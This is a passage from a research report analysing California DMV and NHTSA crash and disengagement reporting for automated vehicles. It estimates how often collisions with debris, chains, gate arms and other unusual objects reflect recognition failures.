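The DMV had planned to collect such a record. Its original proposal kept disengagement reports and made them monthly, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. The abandoned text in the California DMV document would have replaced companies' own wording with standard causes, including separate entries for perception, prediction, motion planning, and localization or mapping. Other entries covered an obstruction in the vehicle's path, animals, and the actions of other road users. Companies would have reported a primary cause and any secondary cause.

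The secondary cause would have let a company record a missed mattress as both a perception failure and an obstruction, instead of choosing between the failure and its trigger. The categories still did not separate a mattress from a parked car, or a missed object from a misclassified one. But counting the reports that paired perception with an obstruction would have given a much tighter bound than any tally of the old descriptions.

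Objections seem to have focused on how the new measures were defined rather than on the loss of the old reports. San Francisco's transportation agency (SFMTA, 2025) supported reporting of immobilizations and some hard braking but argued that companies could interpret parts of the definitions in their own favor.

The change will also apparently leave no public file of test drivers' takeovers for most of the nine months between November 30, 2025, when the last annual reports stop, and August 26, 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets the latter date as the start of monthly reporting under the new rules, and the DMV abolished the old reports before their next annual deadline. The first quarterly reports, which cover deployed vehicles, were due by September 30, 2026. The DMV has published blank templates for the new reports, but apparently none of the completed ones.

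### What the new reports record

Three of the new reports could provide evidence on the share of failures that rare objects cause. Companies must also report mileage and submit their federal crash reports to the state.

| Report | What counts | Who files it | Information about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably | Companies testing with a driver or deploying Level 3 vehicles | Nine cause codes |
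| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it on the scene or remotely | Companies testing or deploying driverless vehicles | A narrative column, but no cause field |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Companies testing with or without a driver | Type of object perceived, its distance and the closing speed |

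System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements. A system failure, formally a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", is a malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Companies must report these failures regardless of simulation results, which removes one of the filters on the old reports.

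The definition in the new rules may introduce a larger problem. A lidar that stops sending data has clearly malfunctioned, but a perception system that works as built and still can't recognize an overturned trailer arguably has not. Fu and colleagues call the first a fault and the second a functional insufficiency, and functional insufficiencies were by far the more common problem in the 2021 reports. If companies report only faults, most recognition failures will be missing. The definition also mentions situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which supports a broader reading, so how many recognition failures are reported will depend largely on how companies and the DMV interpret it.

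The cause codes don't help much in identifying failures caused by unrecognized objects either. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists software, hardware, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, and collisions. Failing to detect a mattress, making a wrong prediction and planning a turn badly would all be software issues. Companies can enter several codes, but none of the other eight clearly means an object in the road. The instructions call for a plain-language description, but they put it in the same column as the codes, and some companies may enter only the code numbers. If companies write full sentences, researchers could sort them as they sorted the old reports, but they would face many of the same problems.

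Immobilization reports cover deployed services, which the old disengagement reports left out. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has fields for how long the car was stopped, how people tried to move it, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or railroad tracks. A cause could appear only in the narrative. The instructions require a brief description when none of the listed complications, such as blocking an emergency vehicle, applies. These descriptions might usefully explain ordinary stalls, or they might only record where the car stopped.

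The definition probably excludes many encounters with strange objects. If a car stops for a tarp that it can't classify and a remote assistant tells it to go ahead, nobody has to retrieve or drive it. The SFMTA warned in its letter that a company might not count a car as unable to continue even if it waits 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help. The agency also objected to the phrase "active travel lane", because companies could decide for themselves when a lane was active.

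Hard-braking reports are the most promising of the three because they include some of the perception stage's output. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* requires reports to include the type of object that the ADS perceived as the trigger, such as another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object, or "no recognized object".

That last entry could mean that the car detected a real object but could not classify it, or that it braked for something that was not there, so it is not a reliable count of unrecognized objects. An object given the wrong class would appear under that class. If a car took a delivery robot for an inanimate object, for example, the entry might be "object on the road", the same as for a correctly recognized box. Failures to detect an object would not appear, because the ADS would not brake for something it had not detected.

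The distance and closing speed could reveal some late detections. To stop for a stationary object, a car must brake at a rate of at least

deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × distance)

A car traveling at 35 mph must decelerate at about 3 m/s² to stop for a stationary object if it begins braking 40 meters away. If it begins at 15 meters, it needs about 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tires on dry pavement. A report of a stationary object at 15 meters would suggest that something went wrong, unless the object had just fallen into the road or come into view. It would not show whether perception detected the object late or planning reacted late.

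SFMTA observes that hard braking can reflect either an excellent response to a sudden hazard or a failure to drive cautiously beforehand. The proportion of events triggered by an "object on the road" or by "no recognized object" would show roughly how often something other than a road user makes test cars brake hard. Calculating a share of failures would also require removing the events in which the car behaved well and adding those in which it missed an object.

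The reports also cover only part of the driving. Deployed vehicles are exempt, and the 35 mph minimum excludes most city streets. The agency objected to this minimum because San Francisco, where most of California's automated driving has taken place, has very few roads with limits that high. Freeways qualify, but *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from them in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". While the ban lasts, Waymo's test cars will spend less time on roads where a braking event could be reportable.

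The DMV could get much better evidence than the regular reports contain. For a system failure, the rules in the California DMV document allow it to demand up to 30 seconds of sensor information from before the event, including camera footage that shows which objects the car was tracking. An engineer could use this to check whether the car had detected an object and how it responded, and in many cases to judge whether better recognition would have prevented the failure. But companies only have to supply this information if the DMV requests it.

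## What automated vehicles hit, according to federal crash reports

The crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order cover the commercial driverless services that California's disengagement reports left out. A company must report a crash above certain damage or injury thresholds if the ADS was in use within the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes a public file with coded fields for the vehicle, the road and the object involved, plus the company's narrative. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) explains that the field "Crash With" can name any vehicle, non-motorist, animal or object the automated vehicle touched. The field does not record whether the ADS had recognized it.

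### NHTSA's count of crash types

NHTSA presented its own analysis of the file, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), in January 2026. It covers 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. A team of analysts used the narratives and coded data to classify each crash by type and record how the automated vehicle was moving and whether it had a safety driver. Light vehicles account for 1,437 of the crashes. The other 56 involved heavy vehicles, shuttles and Level 3 prototypes.

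| Crash type | Light-vehicle crashes | Share | Another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle | ADS vehicle did the striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | 31% | 435 | 12 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 303 | 21% | 285 | 18 |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 287 | 20% | 191 | 10 |
| Forward impact | 144 | 10% | 0 | 144 |
| All other types | 257 | 18% | Not published | Not published |

A forward impact involves only one moving vehicle, which hits an object, a person, an animal or a parked car. The table counts the ADS vehicle as the striking vehicle in all 144 of these crashes. The rear-end figures total 447 instead of 446 because of a discrepancy in NHTSA's own table. The backing row also includes 86 crashes that fit neither of the last two columns: 71 of an "other" type, 12 with no impact and 3 of unknown type.

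In most of these crashes, someone else drove into the automated vehicle. The automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes with the ADS engaged. It was the vehicle struck in 97% of rear-end crashes. Many of the sideswipes happened at the curb. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a second NHTSA presentation of the same data, describes one crash in which a rider opened a rear door into the path of a passing SUV. Passenger pickups account for 24% of the same-direction sideswipes in which another vehicle struck a driverless car.

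An ADS may have made a mistake even when its vehicle is the one struck. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag that it mistakes for something solid, and the driver behind can't stop, NHTSA would count a rear-end crash with the ADS vehicle as the struck party. But Wiacek's percentages imply that the ADS vehicle was slowing down in only about 50 of the 412 cases in which another vehicle hit it from behind with the ADS engaged, and it was usually standing still. Mistaken braking therefore can't explain many of these crashes unless the car had already stopped by the time of the impact.

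### How the denominator changes the share

The 144 forward impacts include 21 with pedestrians or animals and 12 with parked vehicles. The other 111 are classed as "stationary object/other", the NHTSA crash type closest to rare objects.

These 111 impacts are about 8% of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes. In most of those crashes, however, another road user ran into the ADS vehicle, and better object recognition would have prevented few of those collisions. In the four largest crash types, the ADS vehicle struck something 184 times (12 + 18 + 10 + 144), and the 111 impacts are about 60% of that total.

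| | All light vehicles | ADS engaged at impact | No safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1,437 | 1,305 | 1,033 |
| Impacts with a stationary or other object | 111 | 102 | 88 |
| Share of all crashes | 7.7% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Crashes in which the ADS vehicle did the striking, four largest types | 184 | 148 | 125 |
| Share of those crashes | 60% | 69% | 70% |

The share is higher without a safety driver partly because 26 of the 184 striking crashes happened after a safety driver had intentionally switched off the ADS. In 14 of those 26, the automated vehicle sideswiped or rear-ended another car, and in only five did it hit a stationary or other object.

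The 60% is probably too high, because the four largest types cover only 1,180 of the 1,437 crashes. The other 257 include crossing and turning crashes, head-on crashes, sideswipes between vehicles going in opposite directions, and departures from the road. NHTSA has not published how often the ADS vehicle did the striking in these crashes. If it did in all 257, and also in the 74 crashes of other or unknown type, the denominator would rise from 184 to 515 and the share would fall to 22%. For vehicles without a safety driver, the share would fall from 70% to 24%.

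Those low figures rest on an extreme assumption. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a more realistic one. It independently reviewed the crash narratives to judge which vehicle struck the other. Among the 55 more serious crashes it classified as T-bone, angle, head-on or opposite-direction sideswipe, the automated vehicle struck the other one in 11, or 20%. Applying that rate to NHTSA's 257 remaining crashes would add about 51 to the denominator, for a share of 47%. This is a rough estimate, since the 257 also include minor crashes and a few departures from the road. Some of those departures may have ended against a fixed object, which would add to the numerator too.

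The companies' wording could also affect who appears to have struck whom. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a large language model to classify the narratives and compared the results with the coded areas of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact areas suggested that the ADS vehicle did the striking, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, even though its instructions were to ignore fault and go by the geometry of the contact. Jang concludes that the model's answers shifted toward the operator's framing. NHTSA's analysts used coded data as well as narratives, so the wording should have affected them less. If they did miss some crashes in which the ADS vehicle struck another, the 60% is too high for that reason as well.

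Striking another vehicle is also an imperfect sign of failure. Teoh and colleagues judged whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor to each crash, separately from whether it did the striking. In 53 of the more serious front-to-rear crashes, it struck the vehicle ahead in 3 but was, or may have been, the main contributor in 7, so it was not the striking vehicle in at least 4 of those 7. A denominator of failures would include these crashes and exclude any in which the automated vehicle hit something it had no reasonable chance of avoiding.

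### What the objects were

Espeland groups the 127 forward impacts with the ADS engaged by "contributing factors". Most of these factors are the things the vehicle hit. The counts below are calculated from her percentages.

| Object or factor | No safety driver | Safety driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris on the road | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Speed bump or other impact to the undercarriage | 14 | 4 | 18 |
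| Chains, cables and ropes | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Automatic gate arms | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Other objects, including miscellaneous stationary ones | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Animals | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Pedestrians | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Parked vehicles | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 106 | 21 | 127 |

The first five rows make up the class of stationary and other objects, with 88 impacts for vehicles without a safety driver and 14 for those with one. Any utility poles would be counted among the 33 other objects. Curbs could be counted there too, or as impacts to the undercarriage.

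Using the stationary class as a stand-in for rare objects adds many ordinary things and omits some unusual ones. Speed bumps are stationary but common, as are gate arms for a taxi that serves parking lots. A sidewalk delivery robot is rare but moves, and NHTSA would probably count a collision with a pickup being towed backwards as one between two vehicles.

Debris and chains are the objects in Espeland's table most likely to count as rare. Vehicles without a safety driver hit them 31 times, which is 3% of their 1,033 crashes and 25% of the 125 in which they did the striking. If the 32 other objects they hit were also rare, the count would be 63, or 6% of all their crashes and 50% of those in which they did the striking. If these vehicles also did the striking in every crash where their role is unclear, the 31 impacts with debris and chains would be only 8% of the crashes in which they did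 the striking.

These percentages measure how often a rare object may have been present, not how often failing to recognize one caused a crash. An ADS might detect a strip of torn tire and correctly judge that driving over it is safer than swerving. "Debris" could also mean anything from a paper cup to a ladder. In one narrative that Espeland reproduces, a piece of unidentified debris lodged in a car's wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on. In another, a vehicle made contact with a chain hanging across part of a parking lot. Neither narrative includes what the ADS had perceived.

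Narratives about gates are sometimes more informative. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467* reproduces one from July 2025, in which a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot entrance and then drove into it at low speed. The car had presumably detected the arm, since it otherwise had no reason to stop there. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9561*, from December 2024, a gate arm rose to let another vehicle through, and a waiting Waymo car tried to follow. The Waymo car seems more likely to have misjudged how the gate would move than to have failed to notice it.

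In some collisions, a moving gate hits the car. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8602* describes an open gate in Scottsdale, Arizona, that began to close as a Waymo car approached, then hit the car's passenger-side doors. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8357* describes another Scottsdale collision, in which the car slowed and steered left in response to a closing gate, but the gate still hit one of its sensors. The car in the second report had evidently detected the gate, so if its software failed, it was probably in predicting the gate's movement or choosing a path. Four narratives are too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is, but they give good reason not to count every gate collision as a recognition failure.

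The objects may not have been hard to see, either. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations. The reports included collisions with parked vehicles and with what NHTSA called "stationary and semi-stationary objects such as gates and chains". The agency said several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would be expected to avoid (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). A thin chain that a person can easily see might still be rare in the data used to train the software, but parked vehicles are both common and easy to see.

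The public data on some companies' crashes does not allow even this much analysis, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep narratives confidential. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, the latest five of the 14 crashes were collisions with another vehicle or a fixed object. TechSpot's *Tesla robotaxis crashing more often than human drivers* mentions two earlier collisions with stationary objects and one with an animal at 27 mph, but adds that Tesla's reports are heavily redacted. Because of the redactions, readers cannot tell whether a fixed object was a pole, a gate or a fallen tree.

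### Independent counts

Teoh and colleagues found far fewer collisions with objects than NHTSA did. They began with 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded about a quarter of them, mostly for three overlapping reasons. The ADS was not engaged in 107 incidents, and 88 incidents happened off public roads, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways. In 76 incidents, the event was not really a crash. For example, the vehicle ran over small debris, was hit by a parking gate arm, or scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot.

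Only 9 of the remaining 736 crashes (1.2%) were with fixed objects. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 of the 736, so fixed objects account for at most 13% of those, compared with 60% in NHTSA's four largest types. Teoh and colleagues describe their crash types as consistent with NHTSA's, and the gap seems to come mainly from the exclusions. If all 76 events that they did not consider crashes involved objects, adding them to the 9 would give 85 out of 977, or 8.7%, which is close to NHTSA's 7.7%.

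The definition of a crash greatly affects how many collisions with objects are counted, because collisions with debris, chains and gate arms often cause little damage or happen on private property. Excluding minor events removes a few of the rear-end crashes but most of the collisions with objects. Teoh and colleagues also identified 159 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 22 of these, including the only two crashes with fixed objects.

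Jang's count, the most recent, covers reports through August 2026. It includes 2,653 incidents with usable narratives, after excluding 222 filings about parking lots and merging duplicates. In 59 of those incidents, the company coded the other party as a fixed object, pole or tree.

| Count | Crashes | Impacts with objects | Share of crashes | Share of crashes in which the ADS vehicle did the striking |
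|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiacek, light vehicles | 1,437 | 111 | 7.7% | 60%, four largest types |
| Teoh and colleagues, public roads | 736 | 9 | 1.2% | At most 13% |
| Teoh and colleagues, possibly reported to police | 159 | 2 | 1.3% | 9% |
| Jang, public roads | 2,653 | 59 | 2.2% | Not calculated |

The 59 coded crashes may omit collisions with debris that a company coded as something other than a fixed object, and they do omit collisions with chains in parking lots. Jang's language model, reading only the narratives, labeled about 70 incidents as single-vehicle crashes, including all 59. The narratives and coded fields therefore largely agree on this type of crash, though not on who struck whom.

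Single-vehicle crashes also seem to make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. Jang estimates that their share of driverless crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human crashes, depending on the definitions used.

Leaving out minor crashes also changes the mix of rear-end crashes. In NHTSA's full count, the ADS vehicle hit another vehicle from behind about 3 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. Among driverless rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang's figure is about 12 for every 100, though it is uncertain because the numbers are small (the 95% interval runs from 5 to 23). Minor bumps to the back of the ADS vehicle evidently inflate the total number of crashes, much as minor contacts with debris and gates inflate the number of collisions with objects.

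### Changes from year to year

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) counted 130 ADS crashes through May 15, 2022. Of these, 108 were with another vehicle and 11 with a cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. This leaves roughly 11 crashes, or 8%, for objects, animals and anything else. The figure is approximate because companies sometimes described the same crash differently, so NHTSA's categories can overlap.

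Wiacek gives yearly figures through June 2025. They cover all forward impacts, including those with people, animals and parked cars.

| Period | Light-vehicle crashes | Share with no safety driver | Forward impacts as a share of crashes with no safety driver | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2021 | 65 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| 2022 | 148 | 14% | 5% | 1 |
| 2023 | 295 | 70% | 12% | 25 |
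| 2024 | 495 | 84% | 11% | 46 |
| January–June 2025 | 434 | 89% | 9% | 35 |

The increase before 2023 means little, because only about 24 of the crashes in 2021 and 2022 involved vehicles without a safety driver. The share fell from 12% in 2023 to 9% in 2025, but a drop that small could easily be due to chance. The number of forward impacts kept rising, with 35 in the first half of 2025, or about 70 over a full year at that rate.

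More driving probably explains much of this. Teoh and colleagues list 9 million driverless miles for Waymo in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. Dividing the forward impacts by these miles would not give a reliable trend, because the 2023 crashes also include those of Cruise, a General Motors company that ended its driverless service that October. The share could also stay steady while the mix of objects changed, for example if fewer collisions with chains offset more collisions with debris. Espeland does not break down the objects by year.

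The yearly figures end too early to show whether Waymo's May 2025 recall reduced collisions with chains and gates. They also end just as NHTSA changed its rules in June 2025, setting a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe ADS crashes. Fewer reported chain collisions after that date could mean that the software had improved or that companies no longer had to report the lightest contacts.

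The total has kept growing despite the new minimum. Of the 2,450 incidents that Jang kept after checking the narratives, 1,622 happened between January 2025 and August 2026, about twice as many as in the previous three and a half years. Automated vehicles also still hit gates. In June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15671*, a Waymo car hit the barrier arms at a parking entrance in Scottsdale moments after they had lifted for an SUV ahead of it.

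## Assigning causes from crash reports

A federal crash report can list a gate arm as the object a car hit without explaining why. Researchers have to infer the cause from coded fields and a short narrative that the company usually wrote soon after the crash. The Standing General Order also determines which failures appear in the public file, and since June 2025 its rules for collisions with objects have differed from those for most other minor crashes.

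### Which events companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated vehicle does not have to touch anything if its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's impact. The order covers crashes on publicly accessible roads if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to engage the ADS also counts.

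Since June 16, 2025, companies have had five days to report an ADS crash if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. They must report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

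The hypothetical events below all happen on a public road, with the ADS engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the event, and involve no injury, airbag deployment or tow.

| Event | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| The car hits a chain, causing $300 of damage | Yes |
| Another driver bumps the stopped car, causing $300 of damage | No |
| The car brakes for a plastic bag and another driver bumps it from behind, causing $300 of damage | No |
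| The car detects fallen cargo late and swerves around it without contact | No, unless the swerve contributes to another vehicle's crash |
| The car runs over a strip of tire without damage | No |
| A safety driver switches off the ADS and hits fallen cargo ten seconds later, causing $300 of damage | Yes |

The $1,000 minimum therefore exempts very few collisions with objects. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it meant to filter out many of the incidents in which another vehicle struck a stationary automated one. If companies report fewer collisions with chains after June 2025, the new minimum is unlikely to be the reason, but it could easily raise objects' share of reported crashes.

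NHTSA's count of 1,437 light-vehicle crashes shows how large this effect might be. In the four largest crash types, other vehicles struck the ADS vehicle 911 times. If half of those crashes had been too minor to report under the new rules, the 111 impacts with stationary and other objects would have made up about 11% of the total instead of 7.7%, with no change in how the cars drove. Researchers can't simply apply the new minimum to the older reports, because many narratives describe the damage only as "minor". According to IIHS (2026), the insurers' institute that published the study by Teoh and colleagues, "minor" damage was sometimes a scratched bumper and sometimes apparently something like a broken rear windshield.

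The new minimum also leaves out one kind of recognition failure, in which the automated vehicle brakes by mistake and is lightly hit from behind. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the automated vehicle is stationary, but it considers minor "fender bender" reports less likely to lead to useful action.

Companies have never had to report near misses, and in 2026 NHTSA declined to add that requirement because of the extra work for them. This probably skews which objects appear in the crash reports. A chain across a driveway blocks the whole path, so a car that fails to detect it will usually hit it. A car that detects a box late on a wide road may still have room to steer around it. Even if the two recognition failures were equally common, chains would appear in the reports more often.

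The order covers only incidents on publicly accessible roads. Some companies evidently also report incidents in parking garages and hotel driveways, which Teoh and colleagues had to exclude, but a company that reads the order strictly might not report them. Chains and gate arms are common in such places, so two companies with the same number of collisions could file different numbers of reports.

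The 30-second rule has the opposite effect, because it includes crashes in which a person was driving at the moment of impact. For example, a safety driver had switched off the ADS before 26 of the striking crashes in NHTSA's count. The driver may have been reacting to an ADS failure in some of these crashes, while in others the driver's own steering may have caused the collision.

### What a report leaves out

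NHTSA's list of what the public files contain does not include which part of the ADS failed. A company can explain this in the narrative, but early narratives probably seldom include a full engineering diagnosis. Companies must update a report if they receive materially different information, but they don't have to look for it. NHTSA expects them to update only about 4% of the ADS crash reports they file within five days.

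Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without the version, readers may be unable to tell whether a car that hit a chain already had a software update meant to prevent such collisions.

Suppose a file contains 100 crash reports. Twenty have redacted narratives, and 10 of the other 80 describe crashes involving rare objects. The share of all crashes involving rare objects is 10% if none of the redacted crashes involved them, 12.5% if the redacted crashes involved them at the same rate as the others, and 30% if all 20 did. Redaction leaves the share uncertain even if a researcher classifies every readable narrative correctly.

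The order does not require mileage either. Researchers can calculate a share of failures without it, but a change in the share is hard to interpret, since it could come from more collisions with objects or from fewer crashes of other kinds. NHTSA regards the order as an early-warning system for defects, not as a way to compare technologies. If a report looks worrying, the agency can demand more information, including mileage, in a follow-up investigation. This may be enough for finding defects, but it leaves outside researchers with much less data.

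### Attempts to code the narratives

California's collision reports are separate from the federal ones and from the old disengagement reports. For *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), Song, Chitturi and Noyce collected all 233 reports from before 2020 and kept the 168 in which the car had been driving itself before the collision or before a disengagement that preceded it. Cruise and Waymo filed 94% of these.

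Song and colleagues turned each narrative into a sequence of events. They summarized each event in a short phrase, such as "v1 stop", where v1 is the automated vehicle, and gave similar phrases the same label. For example, the sequence S1-X21 means that the automated vehicle stopped and another road user then hit it. They divided the 168 crashes into 497 events and used 35 labels. Each phrase went through a second round of review, but the description of the procedure doesn't include a rate of agreement between coders.

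To group similar crashes, researchers counted how many events would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one crash's sequence of events into another's. A clustering algorithm then sorted the sequences into seven groups. In almost all of the 57 crashes in the largest group, the car stopped before something hit it. Another road user hit the automated vehicle in 155 of the 168 crashes (92%).

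This method shows how a crash unfolded, but it can't separate rare objects from ordinary ones. Hitting a chain and hitting a lamppost both receive the label "v1 hit object", which appears in only three crashes (1.8%). Even careful coding captures few events inside the ADS, because the narratives mostly describe movements. The label "v1 detect v2", for the automated vehicle detecting the other road user, accounts for 2 of the 497 events.

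In these sequences, all three collisions with objects happened after the ADS had disengaged, as did six of the seven in which the automated vehicle hit another road user. Counting struck objects would mean attributing the three object collisions to an automated vehicle, although a test driver had presumably taken control before each impact.

Earlier studies of the Californian reports have similar limits. According to Song and colleagues, Alambeigi and colleagues grouped 167 crashes by themes in the crash descriptions. The five themes include crashes with oncoming traffic and rear-end crashes at intersections, but none concerns objects. Das and colleagues grouped 151 crashes by the attributes on the form. Collisions with objects would most likely appear in one of their six clusters, which contains single-vehicle crashes without injuries, but many of the attributes in that cluster are unknown.

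### The 41 disengagements before crashes

In 41 of the 168 crashes that Song and colleagues studied, the ADS disengaged before the collision. They matched these crashes to disengagement reports where they could and otherwise relied on the collision reports. They attributed none of the 41 disengagements to a perception, hardware or software problem.

The last column below shows how a perception failure could still have contributed. These are possibilities, not findings.

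| Cause assigned | Disengagements | Possible perception failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator precaution | 19 | The driver saw that the car was not reacting to something it had failed to detect |
| Reckless road user | 16 | The car detected the other road user late |
| Unwanted movement | 3 | The car steered or braked for an object that was not there |
| Planned test | 2 | Unlikely |
| Operator error | 1 | Unlikely |

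"Operator precaution" describes the driver's reason for taking over, and "reckless road user" describes an outside trigger. Neither category rules out an error by the ADS. A driver who takes control because the car seems too close to a truck may not know whether the ADS miscalculated the truck's position or planned a narrow gap.

Chance is unlikely to explain why Song and colleagues attributed none of the 41 disengagements to perception, hardware or software. Boggs and colleagues attributed 21% of a much larger set of Californian disengagements to perception and 26% to hardware or software. At those rates, about 19 of the 41 would have had one of these causes. Disengagements shortly before crashes may differ from others, since another road user is usually close by and often behaving badly. But Song and colleagues also created their own categories, and another study might have classed some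 of their precautionary takeovers as perception problems.

The clearest perception failures could also be missing from the 41. If neither the ADS nor the test driver notices an object, nobody disengages the system and the car hits it. Such a crash would be among the other 127, for which the study assigns no causes. The study therefore can't rule out hidden perception failures, but there is no reason to assume there were many, because other road users hit the automated car in the vast majority of the 168 crashes.

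### Comparisons with human crashes and coding by language model

Researchers can also look for causes indirectly by comparing automated and human crashes. If automated vehicles have unusually many collisions of one type, that type is a sensible place to look for failures. Early comparisons had too few crashes to show much. Song and colleagues cite several with fewer than 20 automated crashes each, which did not agree on overall safety. Another, by Banerjee and colleagues, had 42 automated crashes and found automated vehicles to be 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers in crashes per mile. That range is too wide to show much about safety, and it doesn't identify what caused the crashes.

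Teoh and colleagues started with far more crashes, but to compare them fairly with police-reported human crashes, they had to exclude 78% of those that had passed their other checks, according to IIHS. Only two of the remaining crashes were with fixed objects, too few to learn anything about chains, gates or debris.

Reading every narrative by hand is also becoming impractical. NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year, and IIHS describes narratives as "increasingly unsustainable" for studies of the whole database. Language models are an alternative, but when the coded areas of contact suggested that the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle, Jang's model usually gave a different answer. Identifying causes would probably be even harder for a model, because a narrative usually contains more information about who hit whom than about which stage of the ADS failed.

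The model that Khan and colleagues tested on disengagement reports did better, but the descriptions in those reports were supposed to state a cause. A model given a crash narrative might have to guess the cause, and two models could agree on the same wrong guess.

### One narrative, two codings

The Los Angeles report from Platform Aeronaut shows how much human coders also have to guess. A Waymo car stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it. In the notation of Song and colleagues, this is S1-A1-X10 (the car stopped, proceeded and hit an object). Coders would probably agree on this sequence, but they could reasonably disagree about the cause.

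One coder could call the collision a planning failure. The car stopped for the arm, which suggests that it had detected the arm, and then moved before its path was clear. On this reading, better recognition would not have prevented the collision, so it should not count toward the share of failures caused by rare or unrecognized objects.

Another coder could call it a recognition failure. The car might have detected the arm and then lost track of it, or wrongly concluded that the arm had risen. In either case, correctly recognizing the arm in the second before the car moved would have prevented the collision. If the car misclassified the arm, the crash would count under the broad definition of the share. If it lost the arm completely, the crash would count only if the coder considered barrier arms rare.

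The perception output between the stop and the impact would probably settle the question, but the narrative does not include it. The same choice could affect many other crashes. Driverless vehicles were the striking vehicle in 125 crashes among NHTSA's four largest crash types, and 11 of those (9%) involved automatic gate arms. Coding all 11 as misclassified objects instead of planning failures would raise the broad share of those 125 crashes by 9 percentage points without any new evidence.

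A person outside the car may sometimes be responsible for a crash. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, mentions a Tesla Model Y crash that the company reported as a remote operator collision. If a remote operator steered the car into something, the crash might not involve a failure of perception, prediction or planning.

### The 2026 debate over the order

Before Donald Trump's second term, his transition team recommended repealing NHTSA's crash-reporting order as "excessive" data collection, according to a Reuters report that Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* summarizes. Reuters' sources also said that Tesla despised the order and believed the data could mislead consumers. NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it in 2025.

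The debate resumed in March 2026, when NHTSA asked for comments on continuing to collect the reports for another three years. Most of the 14 comments supported this but proposed changes. Three of them show what researchers, consumer advocates and manufacturers wanted from the data:

| Issue | IIHS | Consumer Reports | Alliance for Automotive Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the order | Supports it, with better data | Supports it | Opposes it in its current form |
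| Narratives | No redaction of whole narratives | Strong presumption against redaction | No specific proposal |
| Minor ADS crashes | Align the rules with police reporting, perhaps with a simpler form for minor crashes | No specific proposal | Exclude minor property damage |
| Engagement before the crash | Record the level of automation just before impact | No specific proposal | Shorten 30 seconds to 5 |
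| Mileage | Monthly, by location | No specific proposal | Notes that its absence limits the data |

IIHS also asked NHTSA to keep one up-to-date record per crash, code the crash type, and distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. These changes would make counts much more reliable. But if NHTSA stopped collecting reports of crashes too minor to involve the police, most of the known collisions with objects would disappear from the data. The simpler form that IIHS suggests for minor crashes could keep them there, as long as it still recorded the object and included a narrative.

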